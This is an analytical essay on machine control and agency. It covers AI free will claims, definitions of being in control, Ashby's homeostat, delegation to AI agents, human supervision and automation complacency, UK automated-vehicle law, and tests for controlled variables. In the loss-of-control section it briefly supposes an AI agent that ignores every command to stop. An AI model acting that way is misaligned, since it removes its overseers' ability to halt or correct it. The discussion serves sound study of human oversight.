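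Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* presents the result as a finding about generative AI, but the evidence is much narrower. Neuroscience News reports that Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and fictional killer drones called "Spitenik". According to The Debrief, he looked only at these two but considers his approach broadly applicable to other systems. Because the drones' goals and reasoning are invented, they can show what Martela's conditions imply, but only Voyager provides evidence about a machine that exists.

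List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but objects to the word "functional". Martela contrasts functional free will with physical free will, and List worries that this makes the functional kind sound like a lesser version of the real thing. In his view, free will is only a property of agents, so there is no physical kind for the functional kind to fall short of.

Other philosophers set conditions that current machines are less likely to meet. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial system could be a moral agent without free will. They thought free will requires special internal states that only humans, and perhaps superhuman beings, have. They granted that some artificial agents could have chosen differently and, if they had, could have acted differently. List considers these abilities most of what free will requires, so the disagreement is partly about what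 to call them.

Keith Farnsworth's 2017 condition is harder to translate into List's terms. He holds that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they aren't "Kantian wholes", which are things whose parts exist because of the whole and for its sake. An animal grows and maintains its heart, which keeps the animal alive. A factory makes a robot's motors, and if one burns out, the robot doesn't grow another. It's unclear why this difference should matter to control over actions, since a woman with a factory-made heart valve guides her hand as well as she would with a natural one.

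Martela's description of the agents themselves is also open to doubt. He says that they create their own goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, find that people still specify most of the goals of such systems, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. For example, a driverless car works out the route to the destination its passenger names. Chai and Railton also describe language models' ability to reason about hypothetical situations as relatively shallow so far, which matters if choosing means comparing the likely results of different actions.

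Chai and Railton are open to machine agency in general. They list seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, planning, learning and acting without outside control, and treat each as a matter of degree. They therefore see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is an agent of a limited kind. Their point about goals counts against Martela's description, but it doesn't show that the agents fail List's three conditions, because none of these requires an agent to have chosen its goal.

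## Whether being in control requires setting one's own goals

List's conditions for free will leave open who chose an agent's goals, but Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set goals and then reliably achieve them. A machine that only achieves goals people give it therefore meets only one of their two requirements.

### Setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues point out that influence over other things doesn't always get people what they want. For example, a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry after a great harvest. They also think that existing definitions of control tend to describe how a system reaches an outcome without connecting this to why anyone wants that outcome. Their definition therefore covers both choosing a goal and achieving it. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Keeping an office between 18°C and 22°C is a goal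 of the second kind, since any temperature in that range will do.

The goal has to be plausibly attainable, which rules out travelling faster than light. What is plausible can change, as when landing a person on the Moon became plausible in the twentieth century. The entity must also be able to achieve the goal reliably. Winning the lottery is physically possible, but nobody can do it reliably without cheating. The goal must also not be a foregone conclusion. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will almost certainly get her wish, but nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Frankie's lucky home run doesn't count as control because Frankie couldn't hit it reliably, and Joslyn's ball bolted to a pedestal doesn't count because the outcome was a foregone conclusion.

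Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine how reliable is reliable enough. Suppose a prisoner has stopped wanting anything beyond his cell, and his only goal is to do fifty press-ups before breakfast. He sets attainable goals and reliably achieves them, so by the definition he is in control, perhaps more so than the prison's governor, who wants to keep drugs out and can't. This is odd, but Chin and colleagues can answer that they also speak of being in control *of a particular goal*. The prisoner is in control of his exercise but not of when he leaves. This is a good answer, though it means we learn little from hearing that someone is in control until we know which goals are meant.

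Their case for including goal-setting in control is easiest to see when goal-setting fails. One example is a government so deadlocked that no bill can get enough votes. Its departments may go on collecting taxes and running trains, so a lot of regulation continues, but most people would hesitate to say that the government is in control. Another example is a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can save most of his holiday by changing his route or booking a later flight. If he insists on the original route, he misses the flight and loses the holiday, because he can still steer well but can't replace a goal that no longer serves its purpose.

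### Entities and systems

In Chin and colleagues' terms, an *entity* sets a goal and uses a *system* to achieve it. In the office, the person who decides on 20°C is the entity, and the thermostat and heating equipment are the system. The thermostat achieves a goal but doesn't set one, so it isn't in control.

The entity that sets a goal can also help achieve it. When the United States set the goal of putting a man on the Moon, its government was part of the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers. An entity can also contain smaller entities. A delivery company sets its drivers' routes, but each driver sets his own goals for how to drive. The truck's brakes also have a purpose, but neither they nor the driver chose it.

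Because Chin and colleagues define desires functionally, an entity needn't be conscious. It can be a company, which sets goals through its board and departments. Even the field of mathematics can have the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although it never explicitly set that goal. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be both entities and systems, while less autonomous AI is only a system. Their account therefore requires a will in the sense of choosing one's own goals, and desires only in the functional sense, but it doesn't require feelings or free will.

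They give four requirements for an entity to be in control:

- *It can set and reset goals.* If bad weather closes a road, the delivery company can send the parcels another way, or cancel the delivery if that would cost too much.
- *Its system has a working control loop, which senses, decides and acts.* A driver with the sun in his eyes can't sense the road. A drunk driver may see an obstacle and not decide to avoid it, and a driver whose brakes have failed can't act on his decision.
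- *Its system has requisite variety.* What counts is the range of responses that the system will actually use. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard and still fall short because somebody has configured it never to run at full power.
- *The goals of its subsystems align with its own where they meet.* The company needn't care whether a driver is learning the guitar in his free time. It should care if he scans each parcel at the right address to earn his bonus and then keeps the parcel.

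A thermostat with a good furnace can meet the last three requirements and fails only on goal-setting, so whether it is in control depends on how strictly we apply that requirement. Chin and colleagues add that the decision-making step needs a good model of its environment, but Conant and Ashby's theorem, which they cite, doesn't establish this.

### A machine that changes its own connections

Several steps lie between holding a fixed reference value and choosing a goal freely. One is the *homeostat*, which Ashby built in the 1940s and described in *Design for a Brain*.

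The machine has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet turns away from the centre, its unit produces a current proportional to the deviation, which pushes the magnets of the other three units. Two settings on each connection determine which way the current pushes and how hard. With some settings, all four magnets return to the centre after somebody displaces one. With others, a small push makes the magnets swing away from the centre faster and faster.

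So far this is an ordinary feedback device that somebody may have connected well or badly. But each unit also has a switch with 25 positions, which can take over the settings of its connections. Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. The four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving until the magnet comes back.

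In one test, the operator connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. After a second reversal, three settings in a row failed and the fourth worked. In another test, the operator joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they could only move together, which Ashby hadn't planned for when he built the machine. The machine became unstable until it reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on it.

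Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) describes a second feedback loop that changes the system's parameters when the existing ones no longer keep it stable. Ashby compares this to an automatic pilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round keeps making every roll worse. An ultrastable one would make the roll worse only until the roll reached a limit. It would then try other connections until one levelled the plane, if the plane had enough height left. A thermostat built on the same principle could recover from being wired backwards.

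However, the homeostat doesn't choose its own goal. In Kennaway's terms, it changes the rule that picks actions but not the reference value. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* suggests that we can interpret the values the machine maintains as its goal, and that its changes of structure are adaptive relative to those values. Ashby chose the central position and the 45-degree limit.

One could easily build a homeostat that changed its target, with a switch that selected a new resting angle whenever the magnet strayed too far from the old one. The new target would come from inside the machine, but it would only be the next number in a random sequence, and few people would call this setting a goal. Setting a goal seems to require some basis for preferring one target to another.

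### Delegating a criterion or a goal

One goal is often the basis for choosing another. In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, the computer scientist Sileno (2024) describes two kinds of control. In first-order control, a computer carries out an instruction that somebody gives it. In second-order control, the system uses a strategic goal to select a tactical goal, and the tactical goal to select its action.

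A traveller might tell an AI agent to get her to Lyon by noon. The agent adopts the tactical goal of buying a seat on the 8:15 train. When a strike cancels the train, it drops that goal and looks for a coach, much as a tourist might book a later flight.

The online post that Kennaway was answering distinguishes delegating a criterion from delegating a goal. Delegating a *criterion* means setting a standard that something else will apply when it acts. Delegating a *goal* is a special case in which the standard is an outcome and the recipient has enough different ways of acting for the word "goal" to mean something. Turning a thermostat's dial to 65°F delegates only a criterion, because the thermostat can respond to a cold room only by running the furnace. The traveller who wants to arrive by noon delegates a goal, because the agent can compare trains, cancel bookings, or write to her hotel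 to achieve it.

The difference matters to Chin and colleagues' definition because something that receives a goal usually has to set other goals to achieve it. The agent therefore sets many goals, but not the one at the top. The main steps are as follows:

| | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Whether the furnace runs | The switching rule and the 65°F target |
| Homeostat | How its units respond to one another | The central position and the 45-degree limit |
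| AI agent | Its actions and subgoals | The trip that the traveller asked for |
| Traveller | Whether to make the trip at all | Whatever she judges the trip by, at least for now |

Researchers disagree about how much the source of a system's goals matters. Sileno says that agents can generate their own goals, with varying levels of autonomy, whereas a control system's goals are hard-coded by a designer or by an adaptive process such as evolution. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, regardless of where the goals come from, and treats every autonomous system as a control system. By this definition, the homeostat would be more autonomous than the thermostat because it can cope with more surprises.

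Wolfhart Totschnig sets a much higher standard in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). According to a commentary by Louise Dennis, he objects that much of the debate about AI uses "autonomy" for systems with a fixed final goal. He thinks a fully autonomous agent can change its goals through a process that is controlled by its values and based on a detailed understanding of those goals.

### Goals that nobody chose

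If being in control required choosing all of one's goals, nobody would be in control of anything. To choose a goal rather than pick one at random, we need values to judge it by. If we must have chosen those values too, we needed other values to choose them by, and so on. Nobody has made an endless series of choices, so the series must start from things people never chose, such as hunger, love for their children, or what their parents taught them.

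The best reply is that the definition requires only an ability to set goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that people's goals rest partly on beliefs and values they may not have consciously chosen. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) similarly argued that autonomy requires the right kinds of goals and the ability to select from an existing set, but not necessarily the ability to create new ones. They argued that a deterministic machine could meet this condition. A woman who is hungry and tired can decide to eat before she sleeps, even though she created neither want.

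Sileno discusses a similar series in law. A contract has to comply with contract law, which a legislature passed after an election held under rules that an earlier legislature made. He leaves open where legal systems begin, but points out that in a computer the series ends at the smallest components, which simply behave as control systems. Although those components don't set goals, the larger system can still weigh one instruction against another. Sileno calls a program *code-driven* if it follows its instructions exactly, and *code-guided* if it balances them against other directives that can override them.

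This reply lets people count as being in control despite the regress, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If a woman can be in control even though her deepest goals came from evolution and her parents, then to say that an AI agent isn't in control, we need some reason other than that its goals came from its engineers and its user.

One possible difference is that people can question any of their goals, even if they can't question them all at once. A woman who grew up putting the family business first may decide at forty that she would rather teach. She judges the business by other things she cares about, which she may later question too. If an agent looking for a coach to Lyon reads that the traveller's conference has been cancelled, it can do a little of this by stopping to ask whether the traveller still wants to go, but an agent that just keeps looking can't.

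Changing one's goals isn't always a sign of being in control, though. Chin and colleagues describe someone who watches extreme content online until his goals shift and he quits his job to join an extremist group. They count this as a failure of goal-setting, because an entity should avoid replacing its goals with ones that it can't attain or that threaten its higher goals. But if his highest goals have changed too, there is no higher goal left to judge the change by, and we can't use the definition to decide whether he has lost control of his life or taken it in a new direction.

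### Inferring goals from behaviour

Another problem is that Chin and colleagues let us infer an entity's goals from its behaviour, as they do with mathematics. The thermostat behaves as though its goal is to keep the room at 65°F. If mathematics can have the goal of discovering truths, it is unclear why the thermostat can't have this one.

Behaviour by itself is weak evidence of goals. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey of work on AI alignment, reports an argument by the researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some *utility function*, a rule that assigns a score to each possible outcome or history. We can always give a score of 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else. A marble rolling down a slope then gets the highest possible score, and so does a computer that is switched off.

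Chin and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about heating either. They describe a "smart" heater that tries to heat a room far beyond its capacity and burns out, leaving it "incapable of setting any further goals". This implies the heater could set goals before it burned out, but they don't explain how it differs from the thermostat.

The best way to exclude the thermostat is to distinguish having a goal from setting one. Even if the thermostat has the goal of 65°F, that target won't change when the price of gas doubles or the family goes on holiday, unless somebody turns the dial. Something that sets goals should change them in response to facts that affect whether they are worth pursuing. Mathematics as a field does something like this, though slowly. In the 1930s, for example, a group of mathematicians who published as Nicolas Bourbaki set out to put modern mathematics into a rigorous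 and abstract form, and ended up reorganising much of it.

A thermostat that lowers its target whenever the house is empty is a borderline case. We could say that it sets itself a new goal of 55°F each morning, or that it follows one fixed rule, to aim for 65°F when somebody is at home and 55°F otherwise. Bennett similarly describes an ordinary thermostat by its two switching points. The rule is short and fully describes what the device does, so there seems to be little reason to add that the device sets goals. No such short rule covers what the agent does on the traveller's behalf, so it is more reasonable to say that the agent sets goals.

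A critic could also apply Shah's method to changes of goal. If an agent gives up one final goal for another, the critic can say that whatever led it to do so was its real final goal, which never changed. In Totschnig's account, this real goal could be the agent's values. It may therefore be impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has revised its highest goal or only one just below it. The same is true of people, which is another reason not to make control depend on revising one's highest goal.

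### A pilot on an assigned route

Suppose an airline assigns a pilot a flight from London to Oslo along a particular route. She didn't choose the destination or the route, but we would naturally say she is in control of the aircraft. A definition that implied otherwise would be wrong about an ordinary use of "in control".

Chin and colleagues treat a truck driver on a company's route as an entity because he sets his own goals about how to drive. They could say the same of the pilot, who decides when to slow down and how to get around a storm. But suppose somebody on the ground decides every heading and height and reads them out to her, and she flies them by hand in a strong wind. She still seems to be in control of the aircraft, because she corrects for each gust. This is control in the sense of guidance, and it doesn't depend on who chose the headings.

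A better reply uses the difference between being in control and being in control of a particular goal. Chin and colleagues write

f(g, s) = yes

when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control without qualification if it sets only goals, and uses only systems, for which the answer is yes. To be in control of a particular goal, it needs only some available system that gives the answer yes for that goal. The pilot has a working aircraft and knows how to fly it, so she is in control of getting to Oslo even though the airline chose Oslo.

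This reply gives the right answer about the pilot, but it implies that something can be in control of a goal without having set it. An autopilot might then be in control of holding the aircraft at 30,000 feet. Chin and colleagues can still deny this, because they think only an entity can be in control and a simple autopilot sets no goals at all. But the pilot may not have chosen 30,000 feet either, so the difference between the pilot and the autopilot must lie in what else each can do. Given an altitude below the mountaintops ahead, a simple autopilot will descend to it, but the pilot will refuse.

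That is a good reason to want a pilot on board, but a weaker reason to deny that the autopilot is in control of the height over open sea, where nobody needs to reconsider the target. People who reserve "in control" for entities that set their own goals can say instead that the autopilot *controls* the height, and still agree with everyone else about what it does.

Several parties can also be in control of different goals at once. Chin and colleagues say that a delivery company can't set and achieve its driver's goals about how to drive, but it can set and achieve its own goal of having him deliver parcels on time. Similarly, the airline is in control of where the aircraft goes, and the pilot is in control of getting it there. The AI agent may be in control of finding a seat to Lyon, just as the pilot is in control of reaching Oslo. The traveller is in control of whether she travels at all,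 as long as the agent stops when she tells it to.

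## Who is in control when people supervise or delegate to software

People's authority over software often depends on whether they can intervene in time. Even if a ticket-buying agent always stops when the traveller tells it to, her order comes too late once the agent has bought a seat she can't return.

### Ten seconds to stop a two-second fault

Suppose a program runs the pumps on a pipeline. An operator sits beside a stop button, which the company lets her press whenever she sees fit. A valve jams shut, and 2 seconds later the pressure behind it bursts the pipe. The operator needs 4 seconds to notice the alarm, 3 to work out what it means and 3 to press the button, so the pumps stop 8 seconds after the pipe bursts.

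She has *formal authority* over the pumps, which is the right to intervene. *Effective authority* is the ability to do so in time to make a difference. She has it only when

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the damage is done

Here she needs 10 seconds to respond and has only 2. Even if training halved each of her times, she would be 3 seconds late. Yet she has effective authority over a slow leak that takes an hour to do any harm. Chin and colleagues count too little reaction time as a lack of requisite variety, which makes sense because a response that always comes too late is effectively unavailable.

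A relief valve that opens by itself within a second would prevent the burst. An engineer has to choose its opening pressure beforehand. So people can have some authority even over a two-second fault, but they have to foresee it and act in advance.

People supervising software also have to know when something is wrong. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, the blogger aelkus retells a story about Jessica, a teenager whose old laptop is secretly recording her through its camera, microphone and keyboard. She has every right to switch it off and could do so in a second, but she doesn't know she needs to. The blogger also cites Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his chores and can see that it has gone wrong, but doesn't know how to stop it.

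### Control at several levels

Authority over software usually belongs to several parties. On a web service, for example, an autoscaler might add and remove servers to keep each one about 60 percent busy. An engineer chose the 60 percent and the maximum number of servers. The company decides what the service is for and whether to keep it going. The program may respond to a change within minutes, the engineer the next morning, and the company the next quarter.

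This is *nested control*, in which each level works within limits set by the level above. Who is in control depends on what is being controlled and at what level. Chin and colleagues add that control can be lost at a lower level without being lost higher up. If the autoscaler crashes and the engineer adds servers by hand, the program no longer controls the load, but the company is still providing its service. The reverse can also happen. If automated scrapers flood the site with requests, the autoscaler may keep every server at 60 percent while the bill grows beyond what the company can pay.

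The company has authority over the autoscaler, and its managers can close the service in an afternoon, but they can't adjust the number of servers every few minutes for a year, as the autoscaler does. This matters because stopping a program can do more harm than letting it run badly. A bank whose payment software makes occasional mistakes may have to choose between some wrong payments and no payments at all, so being able to switch the software off gives it little control over the mistakes.

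### Whether delegating a task gives up control of it

Di Nucci, whose work on guidance allows for control without intervening, has also written about delegation. According to a book notice on The Living Library, he describes a "control paradox" in which people fear that machines are taking control, but often introduce new technology to increase their own control of a task.

Someone who delegates a task to a machine can lose control of one thing and gain control of another. A woman who feeds a stove by hand decides exactly when it burns, but the house gets cold whenever she is busy or asleep. If she replaces the stove with a furnace and a thermostat, she gives up control of when the heat comes on and gains control of the temperature. She has lost nothing she wanted, since she cared about the stove only as a way of keeping warm.

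But people often care about the steps too. The traveller's agent might get her to Lyon by noon, but on a coach line she boycotts and after passing her passport details to a reseller. She is in control of arriving on time, but not of which coach line she uses or who gets her passport details, which she didn't think to mention. The more ways a delegate has to do a task, the more often it will settle something the person would have wanted to decide.

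Di Nucci also applies the idea to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives to be better governed, yet many feel they have no say. One reason may be that they can dismiss a representative only at the next election, so they have no authority over how that person votes until then.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm treats control as having several dimensions. As Chin and colleagues summarise his 2022 work, control can be direct or indirect, and robust or unrobust. The woman controlled her stove directly but not very robustly, because her control failed when she fell asleep. Her control through the thermostat is indirect but more robust. How directly a person handles a process is therefore a poor measure of how much control she has.

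Nyholm also denies that control is always good. Self-control usually is, but control over other people can amount to slavery, and he thinks some forms of control over AI may not be good either. The philosopher Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. The comparison with slavery depends on whether the machine has interests that control could harm. An engineer who shuts down an autoscaler wrongs nobody, even if she has complete authority over it. If some future system could suffer, its owner would still have authority over it, but that authority would need a moral justification.

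### Meaningful human control and control gaps

People who want to keep humans in charge of automated systems often ask for *meaningful human control*. At a minimum, this means that a system behaves as its operators wish and that they can correct or stop it before the worst happens. The pipeline operator does not meet the second condition.

Some philosophers think that a stop button isn't enough for control, even when it works in time. They want a system's behaviour to *track* the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. Suppose a hospital uses software to put the patients in greatest need at the top of a waiting list, but the software puts those who phone most often there instead. It doesn't track the hospital's reasons, even though a manager can turn it off. These philosophers also want to be able to *trace* the system's behaviour back to someone who understands what it can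 do and accepts that she must answer for it. If the software's supplier has closed and nobody on the hospital's staff knows how it ranks patients, there may be no such person.

The tracking condition resembles Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness to reasons, applied to people and machines together. They can meet it when nobody is watching, so it suits software that acts too fast for a person to supervise. The drawback is that we can no longer check for control by looking for a person with her finger on a button, and have to find out what the software responds to instead.

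Another worry is that machines create *responsibility gaps*, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame, because no person made the decision. Some philosophers think we should worry more about *control gaps*, in which a machine controls what it does less well than the risks require. If a driverless van brakes too late for a child, it has a control gap even if everyone agrees that the manufacturer is to blame, since blaming the manufacturer doesn't improve the brakes. There is no control gap if a tree falls on a van that braked as well as anything could, though there may be nobody to blame.

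### Why supervisors miss the failures of reliable software

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person supervising it. That person has to deal with whatever the system can't handle, but supervising the system makes them bad at doing so.

Supervision is difficult partly because companies install computers to decide faster than people and take more into account. The supervisor can't check each decision as the computer makes it, so she can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to judge them either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". In high-frequency trading, a program can make many more faulty trades while a supervisor works out what went wrong.

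Attention is another limit on how well people can supervise a machine. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. A supervisor's skills also fade if she doesn't use them, so after years of watching a machine she may be out of practice when she has to take over.

Later research also found that people come to trust a reliable system and stop looking for its mistakes. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey reported that this complacency seems to be worse when people have other tasks at the same time. It affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. People are more vigilant when they supervise a system that fails often.

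A supervisor's trust in better software can cancel much of its benefit. Suppose one program makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions, and its wary supervisor catches 90 of them. A better program makes only 10 errors, but its supervisor has learned to trust it and catches 2. The better program makes a tenth as many errors, yet the number that get through falls only from 10 to 8. A company should still choose the better program, but it would be misleading to say that the supervisor is in control of the errors.

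Supervisors may defer to software even when they have plenty of time. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes child-welfare caseworkers in Pennsylvania who used a program that estimated the risk to a child. They were supposed to use their own judgement too, but were tempted to adjust their estimates to match the program's. A caseworker who always does this has formal authority over the decision but no longer uses it.

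One remedy is to divide the work so that people have something absorbing to do, and to fully automate only the parts that need no watching. Drivers don't need to supervise an automatic gearbox, because it hardly ever fails. They do need to supervise a car that steers itself well on most roads but occasionally makes a dangerous mistake, and people are bad at that kind of supervision.

### Cars that no individual controls

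Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, not an individual, controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Act counts software as equipment, and it doesn't require the equipment to want or intend anything to be in control.

The Act also separates controlling a car from supervising it. If somebody is watching the road, ready to take the wheel, the equipment may be controlling the car, but the car isn't travelling autonomously. Frankfurt would say that a driver who is ready to intervene is guiding the car even while he does nothing, but the Act reserves "control" for whoever or whatever is directing the motion.

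Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would have been an offence had an individual been in control of it, on the assumption that nobody can prove anything about that imaginary person's mental state. A car that drives through a red light can therefore commit an infraction without anyone asking whether it meant to.

Although the equipment controls the car, the responsibilities fall on people and companies:

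| Party | Relation to the vehicle | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Controls the motion | None |
| User-in-charge | Sits in the car and could take control, but isn't controlling it | Tolls, parking, and the driving after a demand to take over has expired |
| Authorised self-driving entity | Answers for the vehicle's authorisation | Making sure that it can still drive itself safely and legally |
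| Licensed operator | Oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge | Detecting problems on the journey and responding to them |

The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, which is authority at a higher level again.

The Act also addresses the pipeline operator's problem. The car can issue a *transition demand*, which tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The rules must aim to make this period long enough for the person to get ready and take over. Meanwhile, the car must keep driving safely, and it must deal safely with the situation if the person never responds. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds the period should last, and the government's consultation paper on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaves the handover to later rules.

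Much of this scheme isn't operating yet. Until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, the Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle, so nobody can legally be a user-in-charge. The government's draft, published in June 2026, would require automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* noted that Parliament still had to approve the final version.

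A separate part of the Act, on permits for automated passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but not under one of these permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver has to sit in the driver's seat, ready to intervene, which is the monitoring job that Bainbridge warned about. The driver also remains legally responsible, even while software does the driving. The software may control the car's motion for most of the journey, but by the Act's definition the car isn't travelling autonomously.

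In November, Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reported that driverless services in London still had no permit, and that the American company Waymo was not expected to start there until 2027. Transport for London can consent to such services or refuse them, but according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*, it can't license or manage them. It therefore has little authority to change how a service runs once it has started. The mayor wants it to have more say, including over the number of cars.

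Auto Express also reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways that month after several incidents, including one in which three of them entered a construction zone. The state had effective authority over where the cars could go the following week, but not over the three cars as they drove into the zone.

Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that knowing what was controlling the car at the time of a crash will be fundamental to deciding who is liable, and that insurers' access to the vehicle's data is still a major issue. The data might show that the software was steering, but a court would still have to apply the law to decide who must pay.

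### Losing control without a machine gaining it

People can lose control without any machine gaining it, as judges do when their courts fill up with fake evidence. Similarly, a pilot who can't see the runway through fog has less control over her landing, even though the fog hasn't gained any.

Software can cause people to lose control even when nobody is misusing it. Suppose several supermarkets use programs to order their stock, and all the programs respond to signs of a shortage by doubling their orders. The suppliers can't fill the orders, and the shelves empty. The managers have lost control of their stock, but the programs haven't gained it, since they can't fill the shelves either. A machine can also gain control without taking it from anyone. For example, a woman who installs a thermostat has more control over the temperature of her house than she had before.

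Chin and colleagues list the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report among works that describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control. They instead define it by whether people can still set and achieve their goals, such as having a reliable supply of food. Either kind of loss can occur without the other. An agent that ignores every command to stop but only sorts old photographs on a spare computer is outside human control, although its owner can still achieve almost everything he wants. In the supermarkets, any manager can switch off the ordering program, so no AI system is outside human control, but the managers can't get food onto the shelves.

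A critic can object that Chin and colleagues' definition is too broad, because floods and strikes also stop people from achieving their goals. They partly accept this, saying that the potential for loss of control in their sense has long existed. But they think the narrower approach can hide a step in the argument, since writers often imply that losing control of an AI system leads to losing control of what we care about, without explaining how.

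Chin and colleagues also mention the view that we never had control of AI and so can't lose it. That view is too sweeping if authority comes in levels. A trader may never have controlled the individual trades a program makes in a fraction of a second, but she can still lose the ability to halt trading for the day.

It therefore seems better to say what people have lost control of than to use one definition for every case. The remedies differ too. A reliable off switch would solve the problem with the agent that sorts photographs, but the supermarket managers already have one, and using it wouldn't refill the shelves.

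## Tests for whether a piece of software controls something

To find out what her ordering program controls, a supermarket manager has to change something and see how the program responds. Full shelves aren't enough evidence, because the program may be holding the stock steady or customers may just be buying the same amount every day. Researchers have developed several tests for control and goal-directedness, and most involve making a change and observing the response.

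### Disturbing a variable

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, set out a test that follows from his view that behaviour is the control of perception. If a system controls a variable, it should oppose anything that disturbs that variable, but only while it can sense it. The test has four steps:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Disturb the variable, and work out how much it would vary if nothing corrected it.
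3. Compare this with how much it actually varies.
4. If it varies much less than expected, stop the system from sensing it or acting on it, and see whether the correction stops too.

Suppose the picture in a video call sometimes goes blurry. The program might be controlling picture quality badly, or it might be controlling the delay before the other person hears us. We halve the speed of the network connection. If the program did nothing, data would pile up and the delay would grow from a fifth of a second to several seconds. Instead, the picture gets blurrier and the delay stays at a fifth of a second, so delay is the better guess. Then we feed the program a false, constant reading of the delay and slow the network again. If the delay now grows, the program was using that reading to control it. If it doesn't, the program must be relying on some other measurement, such as the speed of the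 connection.

Powers tried the test on people. Each person sat in front of a screen on which four short bars of light moved up and down, each with its own random disturbance. Moving a control stick pushed two of the bars one way and the other two the opposite way. Powers asked the person to pick a bar and hold it steady. To identify the controlled bar from the recordings, he calculated a stability factor for each one:

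S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the observed variance of the bar's position, which measures how widely it spreads around its average. V_exp is the variance expected if the stick and the disturbance moved independently, which is the sum of the variances each would produce alone. If S is zero, nothing is controlling the bar. If S is negative, the person's actions are stabilising it, and if S is positive, they are making it less stable.

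For the bar that the person had chosen, S was typically between −4 and −9, which means the bar strayed only a fifth to a tenth as far as expected. For the other bars, S was close to zero in ten-minute runs but anywhere from −1 to +1 in short runs, so a brief test can mislead. When Powers covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the other bars made no difference.

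We can do the same calculation for the heated house. Its average temperature over a day is roughly the outdoor temperature plus whatever the furnace adds. Suppose the outdoor temperature and the furnace's contribution each vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10°F. The expected variance is 100 + 100 = 200. If the room's daily average varies by only 1°F, the observed variance is 1, and S is 1 − √200, or about −13. With a timer instead of a thermostat, the furnace adds the same amount every day, so the expected and observed variances are both 100 and S is zero.

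A controller whose only thermometer is on the outside wall could also score −13 if its formula is good, even though it never senses the room. Powers therefore insists on checking that the system has to sense the variable to control it.

The way a controller's output changes with the disturbance doesn't show how the controller works. In this house, the furnace runs about 45 seconds more per hour for each degree the weather gets colder. But that figure depends on the insulation and the power of the furnace, and any working thermostat would produce it. Powers demonstrated the same thing by changing how the stick's position affected the bar. Most people didn't notice, but the relation between their movements and the disturbance changed to match the altered equipment.

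### Changing how much an action achieves

Another way to disturb a variable is to change how much the system's actions affect it. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) describes an experiment in which six hungry rats pressed a lever for food. When the average number of presses needed for a pellet rose from 5 to 20, the rats pressed faster, and the rate at which they got pellets stayed relatively constant. Yin concludes that they were controlling that rate. Similarly, if we replace a furnace with one that is half as powerful, a thermostat will run it for about twice as long.

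Yin also uses disturbances to tell a purpose from a side effect. A man carrying a sofa into his living room gets tired, and we might wonder whether that is his purpose. He will refuse our offer to carry the sofa for him if he wants the exercise, and accept if he wants the sofa indoors. If we start carrying it back to the truck, he will object only if he cares where it ends up.

Slate Star Codex objects that we can always replace a failed guess about what someone controls with a vaguer one. Suppose we think a man controls how much chocolate he eats. We close the nearest chocolate shop, expecting him to walk to another, but he eats cupcakes instead. We can then say he was controlling his food intake all along. Slate Star Codex suggests that claims about abstract variables, such as a revolutionary's level of communism, may be unfalsifiable for this reason.

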